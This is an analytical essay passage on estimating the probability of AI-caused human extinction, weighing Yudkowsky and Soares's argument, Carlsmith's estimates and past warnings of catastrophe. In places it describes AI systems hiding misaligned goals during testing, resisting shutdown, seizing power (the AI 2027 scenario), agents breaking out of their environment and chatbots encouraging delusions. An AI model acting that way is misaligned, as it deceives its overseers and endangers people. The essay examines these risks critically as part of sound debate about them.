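Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in thirty years. The chance of an impact is close to 100 per cent if everyone ignores it, and perhaps much lower if people try to deflect it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid moon about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres a second. The same change, made years in advance, would be enough to make a similar object miss the Earth. Both estimates of the chance of an impact are therefore correct, and astronomers usually give the one that leaves out human action.

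A p(doom) can assume that people do nothing more about the risk, assume that they make a serious effort to reduce it, or take both possibilities into account, and people rarely say which they mean. Suppose someone believes that the risk from AI is 40 per cent if governments and companies do nothing more and 4 per cent if they make a serious effort, and that there is a 75 per cent chance they will make that effort. Her overall estimate is 13 per cent. She could truthfully give any of these three figures as her p(doom), so people who give different figures may have the same beliefs about the risk.

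The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) allow for people recognising the dangers and working to reduce them, and he writes that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Yudkowsky and Soares instead predict what happens if anyone builds superhuman AI, a condition they state in the title of their book. LeCun's figure of under 0.01 per cent may rest on another assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists it under "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". If that is a fair account of his reasons, his figure already assumes that engineers will avoid building dangerous systems, so it doesn't directly contradict a prediction about what would happen if they did build one, although LeCun plainly disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else.

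*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against directly combining estimates that rest on different conditions. Anyone who averages a published list of p(doom) figures does this.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thinks the problem is fatal because the danger of AI can't be separated from the effort to prevent it. An asteroid comes whether or not there are people, so it makes sense to ask about the risk without human action, but AI wouldn't exist without people. Climate scientists can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But a company that wants to sell an AI product, the reader argues, has to make it do what customers ask, which is already a kind of safety work.

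He is right that AI has no natural baseline, but forecasters can agree on an artificial one. They could estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 if governments add no new restrictions and companies keep spending the same share of their budgets on safety. The estimates would still be guesses, but they would all be about the same scenario.

The condition also affects what a change in an estimate means. Ord points out that the outlook for climate change has improved for two separate reasons. People cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists also found evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which means the risk had been lower all along. If Hinton halved his figure for AI next year, the reason would matter a great deal. If he had learned that AI was never so dangerous, companies could reasonably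 spend less on safety. But if their safety work had lowered the risk, cutting it might bring the danger back.

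## What near-certainty of doom, or of safety, would require

Hinton can doubt almost every step between today's chatbots and human extinction and still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. Yudkowsky, who puts it above 95 per cent, has to be nearly sure that all the steps will happen. LeCun, who puts it below 0.01 per cent, has to be nearly sure that at least one won't. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best-known attempt to justify near-certainty of doom.

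### The argument of the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they want governments to ban the attempt worldwide. They don't number their premises, but the argument comes down to six:

1. AI can become far more intelligent than people.
2. The people who train it cannot choose what it will want.
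3. It will pursue what it wants tenaciously.
4. The world it wants will have no people in it.
5. If it comes into conflict with humanity, it will win.
6. Engineers would have to prevent all this at the first attempt, and they will fail.

### Far more intelligent than people

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks the usual idea of superintelligence is confused. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he thinks such debates reward put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. In the letter he also set out his objections and repeated his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered with his own open letter.

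Pinker objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects a single scale in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026).

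Alexander replies that he needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and the expectation that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Psychologists have found a similar general factor in people, rats and primates. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper which "proved" that machines could never be larger than humans, on the grounds that size is not one quantity either. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason why it should do so just below human level.

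Alexander makes the stronger case in this exchange on whether AI can overtake people. Pinker also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his letter.

But the book's premise is that AI can go *far* beyond people, and Alexander's reply does less to support that. If nobody can say where progress will level off, nobody can be sure that it will be far above human ability rather than slightly above it. Pinker's point about experiments also holds. A drug trial takes months however clever its designer is, so an AI that needed new facts about the world would sometimes have to wait for them, which would give people more time to notice what it was doing.

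### What training produces

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence for the second premise is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them do it. Their descendants now use contraception and consume calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that merely went along with helpfulness during training.

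*The Economics of p(doom)* adds that there is only one way to specify the right goals and many ways to get them wrong. But the number of possible mistakes doesn't show how likely they are. A bicycle, like most things people make, can be put together wrongly in thousands of ways, yet factories usually assemble it correctly.

Engineers also have advantages that evolution lacked. They can choose the training examples, test the model and retrain it when they dislike the results. Today's models mostly do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour is poor evidence while people can still correct the model, because an AI that knew it was being tested would have a reason to behave well whatever its goals. A model can also know what is right and not do it. Soares has pointed to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions even though they would say, if asked, that this is wrong.

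This is a good reason to trust the tests less, but not to dismiss them. Models with bad goals would probably slip up sometimes, as the deluded users' chatbots did, so a long record of good behaviour should lower the estimate at least a little. The evolutionary analogy is a single case, and a mixed one, because most people still want children and love the ones they have. It is enough to make misaligned goals a serious possibility, but not to make them 99 per cent likely.

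### Wanting without feeling

Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, commenters discussing his 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence, which would make an AI seek power only as a means to its goals.

*Consciousness Still Matters*, published in The Hinternet, argues that much of the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes sense only if machines really want things, as conscious beings do. When Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, they answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." Whatever the right word is, Stockfish will defend its king and take an unguarded queen.

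They are right that an opponent doesn't need feelings to be dangerous. But the critic is also right that the difference could affect what an AI does. Stockfish plays relentlessly to win, yet it never tries to stop anyone from unplugging the computer, because it evaluates only chess moves. The third premise requires an AI that pursues its goals just as relentlessly in the wider world, including by resisting being switched off. Companies have a commercial reason to train AI agents to overcome obstacles, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did go outside the environment they were meant to work in. This makes the premise more plausible than it was when the only examples were board games, though one break-in falls far short of resisting people wherever they get in the way.

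### Whether people would survive

A superintelligence would give up very little by sparing humanity. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared about people even slightly could leave them that much and take the rest. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied that Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77, which is the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth's share of sunlight.

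Arnault wouldn't give $77 to everyone who asked, but billionaires give much larger fractions of their wealth to causes they care about. The example therefore works only if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with some liking for people might prefer an altered version of them, much as people turned wolves into lapdogs. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it would leave somebody alive, so this argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in their title.

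Yudkowsky compares a conflict between people and a superintelligence to a chess match. A beginner who plays Stockfish can be sure of losing even though she can't predict its moves. He thinks people can likewise know that a superintelligence would beat them without knowing how. This is his answer to critics such as Marcus, who ask how it would reach the last survivor.

Chess players start with equal forces, however, and a master who gives up her queen can lose to a good amateur. Humanity would start with the power stations, chip factories and armies, and greater intelligence doesn't always overcome such an advantage. *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, gives the example of Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Einstein would have to use force, and the cat might resist him successfully.

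The best reply is that a patient AI could wait until people had handed over their advantages. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, the AI pretends to be safe, cures most diseases and covers the prairies with its own factories and solar panels. Then, in 2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes this passage as an example of what he finds hard to believe.

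The scenario at least meets Marcus's demand for a path to the death of the last human being. A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, but that is only weak evidence against the premise, because other stories could also end in extinction. The outcome depends on whether people would notice the danger while they still controlled the factories, and a prediction of near-certain doom has to assume that they almost certainly wouldn't.

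### The first critical try

Engineers usually learn from disasters, as they did from early aeroplane crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they couldn't learn this way with superintelligence, because the first AI that could kill everyone would do so if its goals were wrong, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Companies release a slightly better model every few months, though, and can learn from its failures, rather than jumping straight from harmless models to superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that however small the increments, some model will be the first that could defeat humanity, and engineers will have learned only from models that couldn't.

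That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the experience would be useless. The first attempt to land astronauts on the Moon succeeded, partly because the crew before them had rehearsed almost everything except the landing. A misaligned AI, unlike a spacecraft, might try to look safe during rehearsals, which is a stronger reason for pessimism. This premise, like the one about survival, depends heavily on what goals the AI turns out to have.

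### Multiplying the steps

In 2023, Steven Pinker complained that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). The length of a chain matters because the probabilities of its premises multiply. If each of six premises is 95 per cent likely given the ones before it, all six together are only 74 per cent likely. To be 95 per cent sure of a conclusion that depends on all six, someone has to be about 99.1 per cent sure of each premise. To be 99 per cent sure, they need about 99.8 per cent, and to reach Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent, they can allow each premise no more than about a 1 in 60,000 chance of being false. The arguments for the book's premises are often good, but they hardly justify that much confidence.

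Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave a probability for each of six steps, conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied them.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
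| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power than to build attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great harm, on the order of $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

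Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10 per cent. Neither figure is directly comparable with Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, because their prediction assumes that someone builds the AI, while his first two steps allow for nobody doing so. Without those steps, his original estimates give about 10 per cent. He still disagrees greatly with the book, mostly because he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that avoiding dangerous goals would not be much harder, and a 60 per cent chance that people would contain the damage if it was.

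### How to make any number small

Multiplying probabilities makes near-certainty of safety look much easier to justify than near-certainty of doom. A sceptic who gives each of six steps towards doom a chance of about 22 per cent ends up with a 0.01 per cent chance of doom, which is LeCun's limit, even though she isn't very confident about any single step.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, an American election forecaster. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him about an even chance at each. That put Trump's overall chance at 2 per cent, but he won the nomination the next year.

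Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they split a prediction into stages like this. When they estimate the chance of a later stage, they don't adjust enough for assuming that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived five stages must be much stronger than Silver had supposed, so his chance at the sixth is better than even. People are also reluctant to call any stage almost certain, even when it is. And they forget that the outcome could happen without some of the stages.

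The mistake about earlier stages can matter a lot. If six steps are each 80 per cent likely and independent, the chance of all six is 26 per cent. If they all depend on a single fact, such as whether training produces hostile goals, it could be as high as 80 per cent. But assuming the earlier steps have happened doesn't always make the later ones more likely. By Carlsmith's fifth step, AI has already done about a trillion dollars' worth of damage. That suggests the systems are dangerous, but it also means every government has had a warning.

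Carlsmith's estimate covers AI systems that seek power on their own, but leaves out some other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to create a plague. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 14 per cent.

Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report and thought its figures were far too low, which he blamed partly on the multiple stage fallacy. His figures for the same steps came to at least 77 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, got 0.5 per cent. Dividing the question into steps didn't bring them closer to agreement, but it did show which steps they disagreed about.

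People who predict doom can make the same mistake in reverse. In a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Someone might list six of them, including companies cooperating, researchers solving alignment in time and governments listening to the researchers, and give each an even chance. Multiplying those chances, as in the calculation that gave Trump 2 per cent, would give humanity a 2 per cent chance of survival. This calculation has the same faults. If companies cooperate, governments probably listen too, and humanity might survive without some of the six, for instance if alignment turned out to be easy.

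One way to check for the fallacy is to ask people for the final probability directly and compare it with the product of the probabilities they give for each step. Bates did this for *Dissolving AI Risk*. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed somebody would invent AGI. Their average direct estimate of the chance that AGI would escape control and cause a catastrophe was 23.2 per cent, while the product of their average answers to the six steps was 18.7 per cent. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent.

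Splitting up the question lowered the answer, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by about a fifth or a quarter. The survey probably understates the effect, because respondents answered both kinds of question in one sitting and may have tried to be consistent. Even so, the survey gives no reason to think Carlsmith would have said 50 per cent if he hadn't split up the question.

### From 18.7 per cent to 1.6

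Bates calculates that the best estimate of the risk is 1.6 per cent, far lower than either of his survey results, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

He reaches this result by treating the respondents' disagreement as uncertainty about what the world is like. A computer picks one of the answers to each step at random, multiplies the six together and repeats this many times. Low results are more common than high ones because a single very low answer makes the whole product low, even if the other five are high.

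For a smaller example, suppose there are only two steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. Multiplying the two chances gives four equally likely cases, with risks of 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Three of the four risks are below 10 per cent, and their geometric mean is 9 per cent, but the 81 per cent case raises the ordinary average to 25 per cent.

The 1.6 per cent is also a geometric average (strictly, of the odds). If the computer picks the answers to the six steps independently, the ordinary average of the same results must be close to 18.7 per cent, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Bates's choice of average therefore makes his figure about one-twelfth as large. If the computer's possible worlds are realistic, the ordinary average is the right figure for a single bet.

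A geometric average is also very sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0 per cent would make it zero, so Bates had to change any zeros to 1 per cent. If he had changed them to 0.1 per cent instead, even a few could have lowered his result noticeably.

Picking the answers independently also combines one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing the damage. If the same underlying facts make both steps likely or unlikely, the computer produces too many worlds in which one step is likely and the other is not. In the two-step example, if the steps were always both likely or both unlikely, there would be only two worlds, with risks of 1 and 81 per cent, and the ordinary average would rise to 41 per cent.

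None of this refutes Bates's more interesting claim, that the risk may well be either much lower or much higher than the average. He points out that a pessimist could also say that if we don't live in a low-risk world, the danger is probably worse than we expect. He concludes that researchers should put more effort into finding out which kind of world it is, especially whether alignment will turn out to be easy. He also doesn't think 1.6 per cent is negligible. He writes that if a doctor told him that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6 per cent chance of killing him, he would have to think very hard about it.

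### When the argument itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that the list of steps is right. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, examines how to interpret very small risk estimates when the argument behind them might be wrong. One of its cases is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Suppose physicists calculate that the chance of this is one in a billion. That is the chance *if their argument is sound*. Experts use the wrong theory, leave something out or make arithmetic mistakes much more often than once in a billion times. In 1954, for example, American weapons designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would take almost no part in a hydrogen bomb's explosion, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they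 had predicted.

The full probability therefore has two parts:

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(argument is sound) + P(event if the argument is flawed) × P(argument is flawed)

Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk of extinction by AI is only 0.01 per cent, and she is 90 per cent sure that the argument is sound. If it is flawed, she has to return to the estimate she would have made without it, say 5 per cent, the median that AI researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or something comparable. Her overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.01 per cent plus 0.1 × 5 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent. That is fifty times the figure from her argument, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

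Someone might have an argument that doom is 99 per cent likely and be 90 per cent sure that it is sound. If he, like the sceptic, would put doom at 5 per cent should his argument be unsound, his overall estimate should be 0.9 × 99 per cent plus 0.1 × 5 per cent, or about 90 per cent. That raises his estimate of humanity's chance of survival about tenfold, from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, although the change looks much smaller than the sceptic's. If he is only 70 per cent sure of the argument, his estimate of doom drops to 71 per cent.

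The formula's result depends heavily on the fallback figure, so it doesn't move everyone to the middle. A sceptic whose fallback is 0.1 per cent ends up at only about 0.02 per cent. Yudkowsky could say that if his argument is flawed, there are others nearly as good, so his fallback is 80 per cent and his total is still 97 per cent. This is also why the collider isn't frightening. Even if the physicists' safety argument contained an error, there would be little reason to think the collider would destroy the planet. AI is different to the extent that the reasons for worry remain when one argument for safety fails.

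But the fallback figure, the risk someone would assign if their argument were flawed, needs its own justification. Unless that figure is also extreme, people who are nearly certain of doom or safety need arguments that are almost certainly sound. With a fallback of 5 per cent, someone can put the risk below 0.01 per cent only if the chance of a flaw in their argument is less than one in 500. Someone who predicts doom can allow at most about a one in 19 chance of a flaw to stay above 95 per cent, and one in 9,500 to match Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent. With a fallback of 50 per cent, LeCun and Yampolskiy could each allow a one in 5,000 chance.

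The dispute between LeCun and Yudkowsky is evidence of how often arguments on this subject are flawed, because at least one of them must have made a serious mistake. An outsider who can't tell which would have to give each argument at most an even chance of being sound. Either man may reply that he can see where the other went wrong, but the other would say the same.

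## What earlier warnings of catastrophe show

Some warnings of disasters smaller than extinction have been right. Many people nevertheless distrust arguments for doom, without looking for a flaw in them, because they think predictions of doom have always been wrong. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would poison people so slowly that nearly every car would be burning it before the government noticed. He was right, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies on tobacco smoke, mercury and other hazards. In most of them, people had an early warning and did nothing to prevent the harm.

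### Four outcomes

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are about to fail. This can turn out in four ways:

- The harm comes. She ignores him, and the brakes fail.
- Action averts the harm. She replaces the brakes, and the old ones would have failed.
- The harm would never have come. The old brakes were sound, so the warning was a false alarm.
- The outcome is undecided. She is still driving on the old brakes.

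If a driver replaces her brakes because a mechanic warned they would fail, she gets home safely whether or not the mechanic was right, so an averted harm is easy to mistake for a false alarm. To find out which it was, she would have to ask someone else to inspect the old brakes. People can sometimes check warnings about larger dangers by testing the supposed cause directly, looking at places that took no precautions, or relaxing the precautions to see whether anything happens.

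A warning can fail to come true through luck, even when the danger was real. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. No country used one in war that decade, so he was wrong to be certain. But during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy thought the chance of war was at least one in three. If he was roughly right, the danger was real and people escaped it partly by chance. Someone who had put the risk at 20 per cent might have judged it well.

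### Why every prediction of extinction has failed

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. So every such prediction on record was bound to have failed, however dangerous the past was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply the same idea to natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists estimate these risks from how often such disasters have happened, but people can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* concludes that counting past disasters will underestimate humanity's risk of extinction.

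Philosophers dispute this. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* accepts that people could never discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases the evidence. Suppose a prisoner has to play Russian roulette six times, spinning the cylinder before each shot, with a gun that is equally likely to hold one bullet or none. If it holds one, he has about a 33 per cent chance of surviving. A guard who hears that he survived should therefore raise her estimate that the gun was empty from 50 to 75 per cent. The prisoner has the same information, so it is hard to see why he should conclude anything else, even though he could never have observed his own death.

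Survival is therefore some evidence that past dangers were small, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of them could have killed everyone. Most prophecies of doom, like Dorothy Martin's flood, concerned things that were never going to happen, so surviving them is no evidence about a danger that could happen. The hydrogen bomb is a better test, but it is a single case with a short history. Even if hydrogen bombs had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year since the first test in 1952, humanity would have had nearly an even chance of reaching 2026.

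Warnings of smaller disasters have left a fuller record.

### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who died in March 2026, made one of the most famous failed predictions of the last century. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) wrote that the battle to feed humanity was already over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes the original text, which put the famines in the 1970s. The revised edition of 1971 extended the period to include the 1980s, but still predicted that at least ten million people would starve in each year of the 1970s.

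That would have been a hundred million deaths in a decade. Famines commonly killed over ten million people per decade in the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, according to Our World in Data (2025), and the figure has since dropped to one or two million. Famine statistics leave out many people who die of long-term malnutrition, so the exact number who starved is uncertain. But the world's death rate also fell, from 12 per thousand people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, though Ehrlich had said nothing could prevent a rise.

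Ehrlich was wrong about both food and births. New varieties of wheat and rice produced far bigger harvests, and India was planting the new wheat before his book came out. Reason reports that the food available per person has risen by more than a third since the 1960s. The world's population growth rate also peaked in the 1960s, around the time he was writing. Ehrlich had dismissed this possibility, comparing people who were cheered by falling birth rates to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero to three below on 22 December and thinks that spring is coming.

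The new crops may well have averted terrible famines, so the danger Ehrlich warned of was at least partly real. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls his warnings overstated but plausible at the time, and other scientists had made similar ones. But his forecast was still wrong, because he had specifically said that crash programmes would fail. He thought growing more food could only postpone the disaster unless governments also controlled the population.

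The New York Times wrote in its obituary of Ehrlich that he faced criticism when his predictions "proved premature". The Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) objects to that word, with good reason. Anyone can call a failed prediction premature if it has no final date, but Ehrlich had set a date for this one and had already moved it once.

False alarms can themselves do harm. Ehrlich wanted compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. According to the journalist Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, the population movement encouraged programmes in which governments sterilised millions of people, often by coercion and in unsafe conditions. Ehrlich didn't start that movement, and the programmes would probably have existed without him, but the coercion was easier to justify for people who were sure that hundreds of millions would otherwise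 starve.

### The bet with Simon

In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome any shortage of raw materials. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and the two men staked $200 on each. If the metals cost more in 1990 than in 1980, after inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

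This result, which people who think environmental warnings are overblown often cite, depends on the decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet in each of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of them, and the decade he and Simon actually bet on was one of his 15 worst. According to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon would have won eight of the ten bets that started in the 1980s, four of those that started in the 1990s, and none of those that started in the 2000s and had run long enough to judge.

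The result also depends on how people measure prices. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* uses how long someone has to work to buy the metals, and by that measure Simon wins 54 per cent of the bets. The original agreement cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the closing date. Leaving out the war years raises Simon's share to 70 per cent, but the War on Terror counts as a war, so this presumably removes much of the 2000s, when he would have been losing. The samples are also smaller than they look, because the 98 periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades.

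The bet was a poor test of what the two men disagreed about. Ehrlich's most famous prediction concerned food, and Our World in Data finds it puzzling that he agreed to bet on metals. Both men were also making claims about the long run, while prices over ten years depend on wars, recessions and speculation. The longer record supports Simon's view much better than his winning the bet does. Over more than a century, the prices of the five metals have barely changed, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

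Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on a list of environmental and social trends, and he turned it down. *Care to Wager Again?* finds that he would probably have lost over the ten years they proposed. The results favour Simon more over a longer period and after allowing for indicators that nobody could measure well. Someone could therefore make either man look right by choosing which dates and trends to include.

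### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to simulate population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources up to 2100. The book concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industrial output. The magazine *Reason* counts the book among the failed prophecies and says it projected imminent collapse. But in the model's standard run the collapse comes in the twenty-first century, and there is no collapse in other runs where people limit births and industrial growth.

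In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the world had stayed close to the standard run. Gaya Herrington made a similar comparison in 2021 with four of the team's scenarios. The data fitted two of them about equally well, one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology prevents it.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scenarios hardly differ before about 2020. In all of them, population and industry grow for decades, as nearly everyone in 1972 expected. That growth doesn't show whether a collapse will follow, so the people who call the book a failure and those who say the data have vindicated it are both judging too early.

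### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they survive long enough to drift up there. Molina and Rowland calculated that ultraviolet light would then break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom isn't used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy perhaps a hundred thousand of them. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. In 1975 the trade press quoted the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, as calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

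Scientists were much surer of the chemistry than of the size of the effect. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that the world would eventually lose about 7 per cent of its ozone. It raised the estimate to about 16 per cent in 1979 and had lowered it to between 2 and 4 per cent by 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that over a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. A year earlier, a sceptic who looked only at the Academy's estimates could reasonably have thought the danger was fading.

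Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out CFCs over the following years. Also in 1987, a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that chlorine compounds rose sharply just where the ozone dropped, which was evidence that the warning had been sound. Chlorine in the stratosphere has since fallen, and ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level by about 2066, according to a United Nations assessment published in 2023. NASA researchers simulated continued growth in CFC production of 3 per cent a year, and in their simulation two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

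The exact figure of two-thirds may be wrong, but the case for calling this an averted harm doesn't depend on it, because people measured both the cause and the damage before they removed the cause. Even so, a 1994 book on environmental scares listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm.

### The year 2000

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers could confidently predict that some systems would fail, and could check by setting a computer's clock forward. Predicting how those failures would affect the world was much harder. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent.

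Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars fixing the Y2K bug, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the United States and had few serious problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But Italy and Russia relied less on old custom-built systems, and a lot of their software came from companies that had already fixed it.

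The Y2K bug could do harm. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Advance repairs prevented many failures like this, but nobody knows whether the recession Yardeni predicted would have come if everyone had waited and repaired things as they broke. "Y2K" refers to both the predicted failures and the predicted recession, so people can find evidence for calling it either a false alarm or a success.

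### Recombinant DNA and particle colliders

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that a bacterium carrying the genes of a cancer virus might escape and infect people. They gave no probability and admitted they had little experimental evidence. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

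No escaped organism is known to have caused an epidemic, which by itself could mean that the containment worked. But American regulators began to relax the rules within a few years, as tests showed that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared. Laboratories all over the world have since done such experiments routinely under light precautions, still without a known epidemic. The warning was therefore largely a false alarm for ordinary gene cloning, but it is less clear whether it was one for deliberate changes to viruses. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding one gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated.

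Fears about particle colliders became public in 1999, as physicists prepared to start a new machine at Brookhaven, near New York. A few people worried that its collisions might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Others later went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider. They mostly claimed that a disaster was possible, not that it was likely.

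Physicists replied that cosmic rays have hit the Moon with similar or greater energies for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. This evidence avoids the objection about missing records, which would apply to the Earth's survival, because people on Earth could have noticed a missing Moon. But one imagined disaster would have spread through space at nearly the speed of light and left no one to see it. To estimate how often that could happen, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed rather late. They concluded in 2005 that natural disasters of this kind happen to a planet less than once in a billion years.

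Both colliders ran for years without incident. That adds little to the argument from cosmic rays, which was already good evidence of safety before the colliders were switched on. There is no equivalent evidence for AI, because there are no natural cases of large numbers of superintelligent machines operating near a planet that people could check for damage.

### Moonshine

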